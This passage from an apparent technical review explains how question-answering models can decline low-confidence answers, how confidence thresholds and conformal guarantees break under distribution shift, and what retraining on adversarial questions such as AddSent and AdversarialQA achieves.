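The harm from misplaced confidence is also easier to calculate when a program acts automatically. Suppose a correct action gains 1 point and a wrong one loses 9, so the program should act only when confidence is above 90%. With 91% confidence in the answer to "did", the expected gain appears to be 0.91 − 0.09 × 9 = 0.10 points, so the program acts. But a SQuAD model that saw the passage without the question gave the exact answer only about 11% of the time. If that is the real chance of being right, the expected result is 0.11 − 0.89 × 9, a loss of 7.9 points.

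Raising the threshold to 95% would block this answer, but also the model's correct answer to the full question. The gains and losses are invented, but the same problem arises whenever a model is more confident on a meaningless question than on a sensible one.

Some actions are also hard to undo. The smartwatch assistant could summon an ambulance after mistaking a television for a call for help, or fail to summon one after mishearing a real call. In a longer task, one mistaken step can cause errors in the next, as with Lee and colleagues' agents.

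Requiring a person to approve each action would reduce these risks, though perhaps by less than it seems. In Marcoccia and colleagues' last experiment, when the AI's answer appeared automatically beside each question, the share of questions that people declined to answer fell from 35% to 1%, and from 39% to 7% when wrong answers cost them money. An employee who sees the model's answer before considering the case may be just as reluctant to say "I don't know". Employees who judge the case first would be a better check, but this takes more of their time, which automation is usually meant to save.

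## Can a model's confidence be used to decide when it should not answer?

Withholding low-confidence answers reduces errors, even on unfamiliar questions, but it is hard to choose a confidence threshold that works for all kinds of questions. A threshold that keeps the error rate to 20% on familiar questions usually allows a higher rate on questions from a new source. Methods that set the threshold with a statistical guarantee have the same weakness, because the guarantee depends on new questions resembling the ones used to set the threshold.

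### Coverage and risk at two thresholds

In selective prediction, a system shows a model's answer if its confidence is at or above a threshold and declines otherwise. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and risk is the error rate on those. Here are a model's confidence and results on ten invented questions:

| Confidence | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
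|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | right | right | wrong | right | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | wrong |

With a threshold of 0.8, the system answers five questions and gets one wrong, so coverage is 50% and risk is 20%. With a threshold of 0.5, it answers eight and gets two wrong, so coverage is 80% and risk is 25%. If it answered everything, the risk would be 40%. A stricter threshold usually lowers the risk, but at 0.9 the system answers only three questions and gets one wrong, with a confidence of 0.92, so the risk rises to 33%.

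Only the order of the confidences matters for deciding which questions to answer. If every confidence and the threshold were halved, the system would answer the same questions and make the same mistakes. Calibration would change a lot, though, because average confidence would fall from 73% to 36% while the model was still right 60% of the time.

The ranking is commonly measured by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The example has 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, and the right answer has higher confidence in 19 of them, so the AUROC is 19/24 ≈ 0.79. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores 0.5 on average.

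Calibration still matters if somebody reads the confidence score. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay, 2022) gives the example of a patient with a 30% chance of developing lung cancer. The prediction "no cancer" will probably be right, but the doctor needs to know about the 30% risk. The paper therefore proposes a system that withholds its confidence when that number is unreliable, even if the prediction is probably correct.

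### Testing a threshold on familiar and unfamiliar questions together

*Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) tested a BERT model trained on SQuAD 1.1. Half of the 8,000 test questions came from SQuAD and half from one of five other datasets (NewsQA, TriviaQA, SearchQA, HotpotQA or Natural Questions), because users of a real system ask some questions that resemble its training data and some that do not.

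Developers cannot collect examples of questions they do not foresee, but they can collect other unfamiliar questions. Kamath and colleagues therefore used 2,000 examples from one of the four remaining datasets to set up the system. They averaged the results over all 20 ways of choosing the two datasets, and counted an answer as right only if it exactly matched a reference answer.

They compared three measures of confidence:

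- **Highest probability:** the probability that the model gives to the span it selects.
- **Test-time dropout:** the model answers the question 30 times, each time with a different random part of its network switched off. Confidence is either the average probability of the chosen answer or the consistency of that probability across the runs.
- **A trained calibrator:** a separate small program predicts whether the model's answer is right. It is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It uses seven features: the length of the passage, the length of the answer, and the model's five highest probabilities.

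The table gives the largest share of questions each method could answer while keeping 80% or 90% of its answers correct.

| Method | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 48.2 | 21.1 |
| Highest probability, with the model also trained on the extra dataset | 51.8 | 22.8 |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7 | 26.7 |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and the extra dataset | 56.1 | 29.4 |
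| Dropout, consistency | 24.5 | 15.4 |
| Dropout, average probability | 57.5 | 29.6 |
| Calibrator with both datasets and dropout | 60.0 | 35.0 |
| Perfect selector | 74.9 | 66.6 |

A perfect selector would separate every right answer from every wrong one, so only the model's accuracy would limit its coverage. The model was right on 81% of SQuAD questions and an average of 39% of the others, or about 60% of the mixture. A perfect selector would show all of those right answers and then add wrong ones until 20% of the answers shown were wrong, for a coverage of 60 / 0.8 = 75%. The calibrator closed about 30% of the gap between the coverage achieved with highest probability and this limit.

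Dropout worked well when Kamath and colleagues averaged the probabilities, but it takes 30 times as long and needs access to the inside of the model, whereas the calibrator needs only the model's output.

### Why examples from a different unfamiliar dataset helped

The model's probabilities were lower on unfamiliar questions than on SQuAD, but still too high for how often its answers were right. Answers with a probability of 0.6 were right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% of the time on unfamiliar questions, so a single threshold withholds too many SQuAD answers and shows too many of the others. With the threshold set for 80% accuracy, 38% of the answers shown were to unfamiliar questions, and only 58% of those were right, compared with 92% for SQuAD.

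Using the model's highest probability as its confidence worked almost as well as the calibrator when all the test questions came from SQuAD, or all from an unfamiliar dataset. So this probability ranks answers reasonably well within one source, but is less reliable when sources are mixed, because the same probability corresponds to different accuracy in each.

A calibrator can correct for this if some feature indicates which dataset a question came from. Passage length partly does, because it differs between datasets. Length also matters because longer passages contain more spans that could be mistaken for the answer. When Kamath and colleagues removed this feature, coverage at 80% accuracy fell from 56.1% to 51.7%. Given examples from a second dataset, the calibrator can learn how much to trust the same probabilities on passages unlike SQuAD's, and some of what it learns carries over to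 a third dataset. This worked best between similar datasets, such as TriviaQA and SearchQA, which both use snippets of web pages. No dataset helped much with HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

Most of the improvement did not depend on the extra examples. A calibrator trained only on SQuAD gained 5.4 points over highest probability, and adding the second dataset gained another 2.4. However, in a test on questions about images, *Improving Selective Visual Question Answering by Learning from Your Peers* (2023) found that examples from one unfamiliar dataset made the selector worse on another.

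Declining every question that looks unfamiliar is a simpler rule, but it withholds many correct answers. When Kamath and colleagues trained the same kind of program to recognise unfamiliar questions instead of wrong answers, the model could answer only 37.9% of questions while maintaining 80% accuracy.

Confidence was also a poor way to find unanswerable questions. On SQuAD 2.0, where always declining gets an exact match score of 48.9, the best threshold on the calibrator's confidence got 54.0 and the best threshold on the model's highest probability got 53.1. A system therefore needs another way to spot unanswerable questions, and even current language models vary widely in this ability.

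Highest probability remained in use as a confidence score after Kamath and colleagues' result, and *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks* (2022) calls it a simple but strong baseline. For models trained on SQuAD, the area under a graph of risk against coverage, where lower is better, was 6.7 on familiar questions, 46.7 on unfamiliar ones and 33.7 on adversarial ones. Much of the increase on unfamiliar and adversarial questions would remain even if the score ranked every correct answer above every wrong one, because the models made more mistakes on those questions.

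### Confidence signals from a language model

A language model's confidence can be measured in several ways. The simplest is the probability the model assigns to the tokens of its answer, but this depends on the answer's wording as well as its content.

Another signal comes from asking the model whether a proposed answer is correct, and comparing its scores for "True" and "False" as the next token. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, calculate

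P(True) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score for "True" − score for "False")).

If "True" scores 2 points higher, P(True) is 0.88. This is a probability, not a certainty that the model states in words.

A model's stated confidence is often uninformative. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Stated confidence also barely changed when Obadinma and Zhu deleted most of a question's words.

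The agreement between several answers to the same question is a fourth signal. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, measures agreement in meaning. The model answers the question several times with some randomness, and a program groups the answers. As *ShED-HD* (2025) describes it, two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "gravity" and "the force of gravity" can count as the same answer. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of answers in each group, then

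semantic entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …).

The entropy is 0 if all ten answers fall into one group, 0.80 if they split into groups of seven, two and one, and 1.61 if they split into five groups of two. The system declines to answer when the entropy is too high.

Asking a model the same question several times and checking whether its answers agree can detect errors that change from one attempt to the next, such as the three different birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai. This method cannot detect a mistake that the model makes every time, and it requires perhaps ten answers to each question.

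Published comparisons differ on which confidence signal is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites one study that favours stated confidence, another that favours token probabilities for less common questions, and a third that favours agreement between answers. It also shows that how researchers measure confidence can change which signal looks better, even for identical answers.

### Setting a threshold with a statistical guarantee

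An operator can choose a confidence threshold by trying several on held-out questions with known answers. But the risk measured on those questions is only an estimate, and the threshold that looks best may do so by chance. Conformal methods add a safety margin so that the risk on new questions stays below a chosen limit with a stated probability.

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for choosing the confidence threshold below which a system doesn't answer. For each candidate threshold, the method counts how many held-out questions the system would answer and how many of those it would get wrong. It then calculates the Clopper–Pearson bound, the highest true error rate that is still reasonably consistent with those counts. If the limit on the error rate is 10% and the required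 certainty is 95%, 4 mistakes in 100 answers pass because the bound is about 8.9%, but 5 mistakes fail because it is about 10.2%. With these settings, a threshold at which the system answers fewer than 29 held-out questions can't pass even with no mistakes. Among the thresholds that pass, the method picks the one at which the system answers the most questions.

*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) points out that some earlier conformal guarantees limit the probability of a wrong answer across all questions, including those the system declines, rather than the error rate among the answers a user receives. A system that answers 10 of 100 questions and gets 4 wrong has a 4% error rate by that measure, but 40% of its answers are wrong.

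Safety margins make a model answer fewer questions. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (Lin and Dong, 2026) describes a method meant to keep the error rate among accepted answers at or below 15% while declining fewer questions. Each wrong answer accepted adds 0.85 to a running total and each right one subtracts 0.15, so the error rate is within the limit when the total is zero or less. The method requires this of the chosen confidence threshold and every stricter one, and adds a small margin that shrinks as the number of held-out questions grows.

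The condition on stricter thresholds guards against lucky results. Suppose the error limit is 25% in the ten-question example. A threshold of 0.5 meets it exactly, with two mistakes in eight answers. But at a threshold of 0.9, one answer in three is wrong, so the method would reject 0.5 as well.

Lin and Dong tested two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about passages, and MedMCQA, a medical multiple-choice test. They repeated each experiment on 100 random splits of the questions into held-out and test sets. The table shows the average of the two models' results.

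| Dataset and method | Error rate among accepted answers (%) | Answers accepted (%) | Divisions in which the error rate exceeded 15% (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA, no safety margin | 16.4 | 58.6 | 64.0 |
| CoQA, Clopper–Pearson | 12.4 | 39.1 | 2.5 |
| CoQA, Lin and Dong | 14.3 | 46.2 | 12.5 |
| MedMCQA, no safety margin | 16.7 | 64.3 | 68.5 |
| MedMCQA, Clopper–Pearson | 11.8 | 51.4 | 1.5 |
| MedMCQA, Lin and Dong | 13.8 | 58.7 | 8.0 |

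The threshold without a margin exceeded the limit in about two thirds of the divisions. Lin and Dong's method accepted 7 percentage points more answers than Clopper–Pearson, but it exceeded the limit more often. Its guarantee holds only as the number of held-out questions approaches infinity. On CoQA, it exceeded the 15% limit in 26% of divisions with 100 held-out questions and in 12% with 1,500.

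No threshold can help if the model makes too many mistakes even when it is most confident. With an error limit of 5%, the method found no acceptable threshold in 16% of data splits on CoQA and 22% on MedMCQA. A better confidence signal lets the system accept more answers. On CoQA, a variant of semantic entropy that gives more weight to important words ranked answers better than the original (for Llama, an AUROC of 0.735 instead of 0.691) and raised the share accepted by about 3.5 percentage points.

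### Why the guarantee fails after a shift

All of these guarantees require the held-out and new questions to come from the same source, or more exactly to be exchangeable, which means that shuffling the two sets together would not change how likely any result is. The model's mistakes on the held-out questions then show how often it will be wrong on new ones, but they set no limit on its mistakes on questions from elsewhere. In Kamath and colleagues' results, the same probability went with an accuracy of 80% on SQuAD and 45% on other datasets.

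Even a change in the mix of familiar questions can push errors above the intended limit. When Salem and colleagues changed the proportions of question groups, the standard method exceeded its error limit in up to 47% of trials. They then set a separate threshold for each group, such as hard questions on one subject. On ARC Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, this kept the two more accurate of their three models within the limit in all 500 trials. But those models answered 22 to 37 percentage points fewer questions, and on the harder MMLU-Pro one of them declined every question.

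A conformal guarantee can fail when an operator changes how the model is run, even if the questions stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested a conformal method on eight small models. The method was supposed to produce a set of options that included the right answer 90% of the time. It did so 90.2% of the time when the settings stayed the same, but it did not maintain that rate when they changed.

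A threshold can also happen to work on a test other than the one it was set on. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) set thresholds on LongFact, a test of long factual answers, and applied them to a similar test, FactScore. Risk stayed broadly in line with the targets, although the trade-off between risk and coverage got worse. The thresholds may have still worked because both tests involve the same kind of task.

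Another solution is to keep adjusting the threshold. Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, let the system update its threshold after each user's thumbs up or thumbs down, without assuming that questions come from a fixed source. If an answer with a confidence of 0.8 gets a thumbs down, the system can infer that it would have made the same error at every lower threshold. The authors prove that any excess over the error limit shrinks on average as questions accumulate, and their method kept risk near its target when the questions switched between TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

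The guarantee holds over the long run, so the first users after a shift may still get too many wrong answers. It also relies on users to report mistakes, which users in Potts and Sudhof's sample of ChatGPT conversations usually did not do.

### Moving an abstention rule from TriviaQA to Natural Questions

Terven and colleagues directly tested whether a rule for declining carries over to a new dataset. They had the open-weight model Qwen3-14B answer general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA without a passage to consult. A right answer earned 1 − t points, a wrong one lost t and declining scored 0, with t set to 0.65 or 0.85. As in Kalai and colleagues' proposal, answering has a positive expected score only when the chance of being right is above t.

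The first method showed an answer if P(True) was above a threshold t. The second did the same after adjusting P(True) to match accuracy on 500 held-out TriviaQA questions. The third used a copy of the model that had been trained on 8,000 answers to TriviaQA questions to judge whether answers were right, and was calibrated in the same way. Each rule was then applied, without changes, to 500 questions from Natural Questions, which people had typed into Google. The table gives averages over both thresholds, except for the error rates, which are calculated from all the answers pooled together.

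| Method | TriviaQA: score | Coverage (%) | Errors among answers (%) | Natural Questions: score | Coverage (%) | Errors among answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to decline when unsure | −0.141 | 79.4 | 42.9 | −0.279 | 57.1 | 74.1 |
| P(True) | −0.075 | 71.0 | 35.7 | −0.229 | 50.7 | 70.4 |
| P(True), calibrated | +0.024 | 20.2 | 23.0 | −0.031 | 10.7 | 63.6 |
| Trained selector | +0.043 | 30.9 | 14.5 | −0.012 | 9.5 | 43.0 |
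| Always declining | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 | – |

On TriviaQA, the trained selector answered more questions than calibrated P(True) and made fewer errors. It also did better than calibrated P(True) on Natural Questions, but no method there beat always declining. At the threshold of 0.85, answers had to be right 85% of the time to earn points. The selector's answers were right 89% of the time on TriviaQA and 66% on Natural Questions.

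Some of the errors were grading mistakes, because the grading program required an exact match. When a person reviewed 150 responses with help from ChatGPT, 40 that the program had marked wrong turned out to be right. With those corrections, the selector scored −0.004 on Natural Questions, too close to zero to tell whether it was better or worse than declining to answer. The review covered only some of the answers, so the true score could be higher.

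Terven and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train the model itself to decline, testing four variants with three runs each. The best variant on TriviaQA scored only +0.009, and differences between variants changed direction from run to run. The experiment used one model and a small computing budget, so it does not establish that such training can't work.

### Which signals survive a shift best?

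Agreement between sampled answers has the best record so far, though only a few studies compare it with other signals after a shift in the data. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a method based on agreement had a calibration error of 0.08 after a change of language, compared with 0.14 for token probabilities. It also did best when it was moved between mathematics datasets, and its advantage was clearest when it was moved between question-answering datasets.

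*Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* (2026) tested confidence signals on a related task, finding names in financial text, and then on news and tweets. The share of sampled answers that agreed was much better calibrated than the probability of the extracted words, with a calibration error of 0.10 to 0.12 compared with 0.36 to 0.41. But the probability was slightly better at ranking right answers above wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.690 on news and 0.721 on tweets, compared with 0.671 and 0.682 for agreement.

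The signal that worked best on familiar text was not the best on unfamiliar text. The confidence of an encoder, such as BERT, had an AUROC of 0.922 on familiar text but only 0.633 on news and 0.615 on tweets. The language model's word probability started lower, at 0.801, but fell much less. Terven and colleagues' trained selector fell from 0.852 on TriviaQA to 0.787 on Natural Questions, while P(True) fell further, from 0.779 to 0.648.

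Classifiers trained on a model's internal activity have done worse. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that such detectors failed to carry over even between similar question-answering datasets, and suggests that they may have learned cues specific to one dataset. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trained a classifier to predict semantic entropy instead of correctness. This classifier detected errors better on unfamiliar tasks and needed only one answer per question.

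Agreement can also be misleading after a shift. In the financial study, answers with the highest agreement were less reliable than those with somewhat lower agreement, because the model sometimes made the same mistake every time. A stricter threshold would then remove good answers and keep bad ones, as in the ten-question example at 0.9.

Disagreement among a model's answers could also be a better warning than low stated confidence when a question is damaged, since Obadinma and Zhu's models changed their answers more often as words were deleted. But Obadinma and Zhu compared answers across stages of deletion, not several answers to the same damaged question, so a model might still answer each fragment consistently.

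A threshold based on any of these signals is unsafe to reuse without checking it. Salem and colleagues report that setting the thresholds again after a change of prompt restored the error limits, but this requires questions with known answers from the new conditions. Developers rarely have these for questions they did not expect.

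## Does training on the failures remove them?

Training a model on examples it got wrong usually fixes its errors on examples of the same kind, but often does little for other kinds. Gains have carried over best when the training examples were varied, and accuracy has dropped least when the training data still included ordinary questions.

### Retraining on AddSent sentences

Jia and Liang tried to make BiDAF resist distractors by adding distractors to its training data. Having crowdworkers correct a sentence for every training question would have cost too much, so they used their program's raw sentences, grammar mistakes included. They trained one copy of BiDAF on both the ordinary and altered questions, and another on the ordinary questions alone. The table gives F1 scores.

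| Test questions | Trained on ordinary questions | Trained on ordinary and altered questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| AddSent | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| AddSent, with the sentence moved and new fake answers | 34.3 | 39.2 |

Retraining recovered most of the accuracy the model had lost to AddSent and barely lowered its accuracy on ordinary questions. Jia and Liang then moved the added sentence from the end of the paragraph to the start and used a new set of fake answers, with Charles Babbage replacing Jeff Dean as the fake person. On this version of the attack, the retrained model scored only 5 points higher than the model trained without distractors.

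Jia and Liang suggest that the model had only learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual fake answers. Both habits work against AddSent, which always puts its sentence last and has only 26 fake answers. The test changed both the sentence's position and the fake answers, so it doesn't separate the two habits. A model that ignored the last sentence of every paragraph would get many ordinary questions wrong, but this one lost only 0.7 points on them. It must have recognised added sentences somehow, and the familiar fake answers are an obvious clue it could have used.

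Image researchers can generate new attacks against the current version of a model at every training step. Jia and Liang point out that this isn't feasible with slow attacks like theirs. They therefore trained BiDAF on one fixed set of distractors from one program, which made it easy for the model to learn patterns specific to that program.

### Training a model to be unsure of shortened questions

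A question that has shrunk to "did" has no right answer, so a developer can't add it to the training data with a correct label. Feng and colleagues instead trained their models to be unsure of such inputs. They ran input reduction on every training example, kept the shortest versions, and continued training to maximise

Σ log f(y | x) + λ Σ H(f(y | x̃)).

The first sum covers the ordinary examples x and rises with the probability of the correct answer y, as in normal training. The second covers the reduced examples x̃. H is the entropy of the model's probabilities, which is highest when the model spreads them evenly over the possible answers. With two possible answers, H is 0.30 when the probabilities are 0.91 and 0.09, and 0.69 when both are 0.5. λ is the weight of the second sum, and was 0.001 for SQuAD.

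They then ran input reduction again on the retrained models. The table gives each result before and after the extra training. The human figures for SNLI are averages over its three classes.

| Task | Model's score on ordinary inputs | Words left after reduction | Human score on reduced inputs | People who preferred the reduced version to a random cut (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 77.41 → 78.03 | 2.27 → 4.97 | 31.72 → 51.61 | 53.7 → 62.8 |
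| SNLI | 85.71 → 85.72 | 1.50 → 2.20 | 47.0 → 48.9 | 47.6 → 55.5 |
| VQA | 61.61 → 61.54 | 2.30 → 2.87 | 40.60 → 51.85 | 61.6 → 61.9 |

After this training, the models kept their accuracy on ordinary inputs. On SQuAD, the reduced questions became twice as long, and people answering them regained about 40% of the 49 points of accuracy they had lost when most of the question was missing. The Tesla question, which had shrunk to "did" with a probability of 0.91, now shrank to "spend Astor money on ?" with a probability of 0.52. Another reduced question changed from "Who the defeat the" to "Who Broncos defeat AFC Championship game", which a reader of the passage could answer. The gains on SNLI were much smaller, and people's scores fell slightly on the examples labelled "neither".

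As a check, Feng and colleagues also trained models on questions cut at random to the same lengths. This neither improved accuracy nor made the reduced questions longer. They did not test why, but a likely reason is that random cuts seldom contain the words that keep a model confident. Longpre and colleagues found that models scored much higher on one another's reduced questions than on random cuts of the same length. If a model is already fairly unsure of a random cut, training it to be unsure changes little. Input reduction finds the fragments on which the model is wrongly confident, so there is more for training to correct.

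As with AddSent, the same procedure produced both the training examples and the test examples, so the experiment doesn't establish that the retrained models would also be less confident when someone replaces a name or shuffles the words.

### Questions that people wrote to beat a model

People can produce more varied failures than a program with fixed rules. For *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) showed crowdworkers a SQuAD passage and asked them to write a question and highlight its answer. A model trained on SQuAD then answered the question. If its answer had an F1 above 40% against the highlighted one, the worker had to try again, so answering "New York City" instead of "New York" did not count as a failure.

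For AdversarialQA, workers tried to write questions that a model would answer incorrectly. The dataset has 12,000 questions collected against each of three models, BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa. Workers beat BiDAF on 59% of attempts, BERT on 47% and RoBERTa on 44%. The questions that beat the stronger models were also harder for people, who scored 78.5 F1 on the BiDAF set and 73.7 on the RoBERTa set.

The researchers then trained new copies of the models on these questions. The table gives RoBERTa's F1. The first four rows each use 10,000 training questions.

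| Training questions | SQuAD | Written against BiDAF | Written against BERT | Written against RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 82.8 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 |
| Written against BiDAF | 80.0 | 64.3 | 51.5 | 39.9 |
| Written against BERT | 75.1 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 38.8 |
| Written against RoBERTa | 72.1 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 |
| All of SQuAD | 86.3 | 64.3 | 43.5 | 26.7 |
| All of SQuAD and all three sets | 86.9 | 74.1 | 65.1 | 52.7 |

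Whether training on failures helps depends on the model being trained as well as the examples. Training RoBERTa on questions written to fool BiDAF, a weaker model, raised its score on questions written to fool RoBERTa from 22.1 to 39.9, almost as much as training on that kind of question directly. Training BiDAF on the questions that had fooled it lowered its score on such questions from 15.7 to 11.6, and its SQuAD score from 54.3 to 20.9.

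Training RoBERTa on adversarial questions instead of ordinary ones lowered its SQuAD score, and the drop was larger when the questions had been written to fool a stronger model. Adding the adversarial questions to the full SQuAD training set avoided this loss. Even with this combined training, RoBERTa still scored 21 points below people on the questions written to fool it.

Some of the failures were specific to one trained copy of a model. The copy of BERT that workers had to beat got none of its test questions exactly right, by design, but copies trained on the same data in a different random order got 19% right. A gain from training on the failures means little unless it is larger than this, as the gains for BERT and RoBERTa were.

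### Do adversarial questions make better training data than ordinary ones?

Bartolo and colleagues compared their questions with SQuAD questions that different people had written years earlier. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) instead randomly assigned 741 crowdworkers to write questions meant to fool BERT, questions meant to fool ELECTRA, or ordinary questions with no model involved. All three groups worked from the same passages, wrote five questions for each and received the same basic pay, plus a bonus for each question that fooled a model.

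Three training sets each held about 11,300 questions from the BERT experiment. The first contained only questions that had fooled BERT. The second was a random sample of the questions the same workers had written, whether or not they had fooled BERT. The third came from the group with no model. The table shows RoBERTa's F1 after training on each set.

| Test | Questions that fooled BERT | Random sample from workers trying to fool BERT | Ordinary questions |
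|---|---|---|---|
| AdversarialQA, written against RoBERTa | 32.2 | 31.6 | 23.4 |
| DROP | 46.8 | 51.2 | 38.9 |
| SQuAD | 77.6 | 81.4 | 82.2 |
| NewsQA | 50.7 | 56.1 | 61.9 |
| TriviaQA | 45.9 | 52.5 | 58.3 |
| SearchQA | 21.5 | 23.6 | 33.0 |

Training on adversarial questions helped on tests made in a similar way, including DROP, whose question writers also had to beat a BiDAF model. It worked less well than training on ordinary questions on most other tests. When Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT instead of RoBERTa, training on ordinary questions gave significantly better results on 9 of the 12 datasets from the MRQA competition, and by more than 10 points of exact match on 6 of them.

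The workers' incentives explain part of this. BERT was probably good at finding dates, so workers who wanted the bonus had reason to stop asking for them. In equally large held-out sets, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 103 of the questions from workers trying to fool BERT and 50 of the questions that did fool it. A model trained on the questions that fooled BERT therefore gets little practice with a common kind of question. Models trained on the random sample also did better on most tests than models trained on the successful questions, so the questions that fail to fool the model are useful training data too.

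The two experiments agree better than their conclusions suggest. In Bartolo and colleagues' experiment, RoBERTa scored 62.8 on Natural Questions after training on ordinary questions, 66.9 after training on questions written against BiDAF, and 61.6 after training on questions written against RoBERTa. Writers can fool a weak model with most kinds of question, but they need unusual ones to fool a strong model. Kaushik and colleagues collected their adversarial questions using only strong models. Mixing those questions with 23,100 ordinary ones reduced the losses but often did not remove them.

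### Repeating the process, and testing against people

*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) is a website that turns this kind of data collection into a cycle. People write examples to fool the current model, other people check them, and developers train the next model on the results. AdversarialQA was the first round for question answering. In the second, people tried to fool a RoBERTa model trained on SQuAD and AdversarialQA. Over the two rounds, the models were wrong on 33.74% of 36,406 examples, counting only errors that a person had confirmed.

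Kiela and colleagues acknowledge that a model could improve on the latest round of examples and get worse on earlier rounds, because the people who write the examples concentrate on the weakness they found most recently. They recommend testing on every round and on ordinary data. They also accept that examples collected against today's models may not be hard for future ones.

*Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021) extended AdversarialQA with machine-written questions. One model picked likely answers in a passage, and another, trained on SQuAD and AdversarialQA questions, wrote a question for each. Six question-answering models then answered each question. The researchers kept a question if at least five of the six gave the intended answer, replaced the answer if at least two agreed on a different one, and discarded most of the rest.

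The resulting RoBERTa models were tested on AdversarialQA and against new crowdworkers, who were randomly assigned a model and earned a bonus for asking questions it answered incorrectly.

| Training data | F1 on questions written against RoBERTa | Share of new questions that beat the model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 26.4 | 20.7 |
| SQuAD and AdversarialQA | 53.1 | 17.6 |
| The same, after 314,811 machine-written questions | 58.0 | 8.8 |
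| The same, after 1.5 million more | 57.8 | 12.3 |

Training on AdversarialQA doubled the score on the fixed test, but people could still beat the model almost as often, so much of the gain was probably specific to questions of that style. Training on the machine-written questions added only 5 points on the fixed test but halved how often people beat the model. A fixed adversarial test therefore seems to be a poor guide to how a model will do against people trying to beat it. The model trained on the most machine-written questions was easier to beat than the one trained on fewer, though this could be chance.

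Training on the machine-written questions also raised scores on nine of the twelve MRQA datasets, by up to 8.8 points on SearchQA. This is much better evidence of general improvement than the AddSent retraining provided, and the variety of the questions may explain the improvement. However, the largest training set lowered the TriviaQA score from 70.8 to 65.5.

### Reformatted and mistyped prompts in language models

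Language models are much more expensive to retrain, so some researchers try to correct them with small changes. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, start from the observation that harmless changes to a prompt often shift a model's internal outputs in a consistent direction. If M(x) is one such output for the input x, they replace it with

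M*(x) = M(x) − b(x),

where b(x) estimates the shift that the changes cause. They fit b by linear regression on pairs of clean and altered prompts. This requires no correct answers, but it does require access to the model's parameters.

The experiments used versions of Llama, Olmo and Qwen with 7 to 8 billion parameters on classification tasks. One kind of change altered the prompt's layout, and the other added typing errors, markup, or invisible and look-alike characters. The table gives averages over tasks, with both losses as percentages of the model's original accuracy on clean prompts.

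| Model and change | Accuracy lost to the change (%) | Share of that loss recovered (%) | Accuracy lost on clean prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, layout | 26.2 | 20.1 | 4.9 |
| Olmo, layout | 16.7 | 67.8 | 3.7 |
| Qwen, layout | 17.9 | 93.4 | 2.9 |
| Llama, text errors | 21.3 | 66.4 | 16.4 |
| Olmo, text errors | 26.9 | 51.1 | 12.8 |
| Qwen, text errors | 2.8 | 55.2 | 1.1 |

The gains carried over to layouts that were not used to fit the correction. The researchers did not test the correction on distractors or unanswerable questions. They chose tasks on which the changes had lowered accuracy by more than 1%, so the losses in the table are probably larger than usual.

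The correction is worthwhile only if enough prompts are damaged. For Llama with text errors, it regains about 14% of the original accuracy on a damaged prompt (66.4% of the 21.3% lost) but loses 16.4% on a clean one, so it helps only if more than about half of all prompts are damaged. For Qwen with changed layouts, the threshold is about 15%. Individual results can differ greatly from the averages. On one task, the correction made Olmo less accurate on both altered and clean prompts.

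In an early test on questions that require a written answer, text errors lowered Qwen's exact-match score on GSM8K by 34.3 points. Correcting one of the model's early layers recovered 69% of this loss, but correcting a late layer increased the loss by about 80%.

Ordinary fine-tuning on altered prompts has had mixed results. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues found that LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters, worked well when they had the correct answers to train on. But they cite a 2025 study of 52 tasks by Seleznyov and colleagues, in which LoRA did not consistently make models more robust, even when the training data included altered prompts.

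### Training models to decline

Attempts to train models to decline have had similar problems. When Welbl and colleagues trained BERT on swapped names, it refused more questions that it should have answered. Terven and colleagues used reinforcement learning, and their model scored hardly better than one that always declines. Liu and colleagues' detector reduced accuracy only slightly, but they trained it on the same kind of problem as their main test, and its gains were smaller on simpler word problems.

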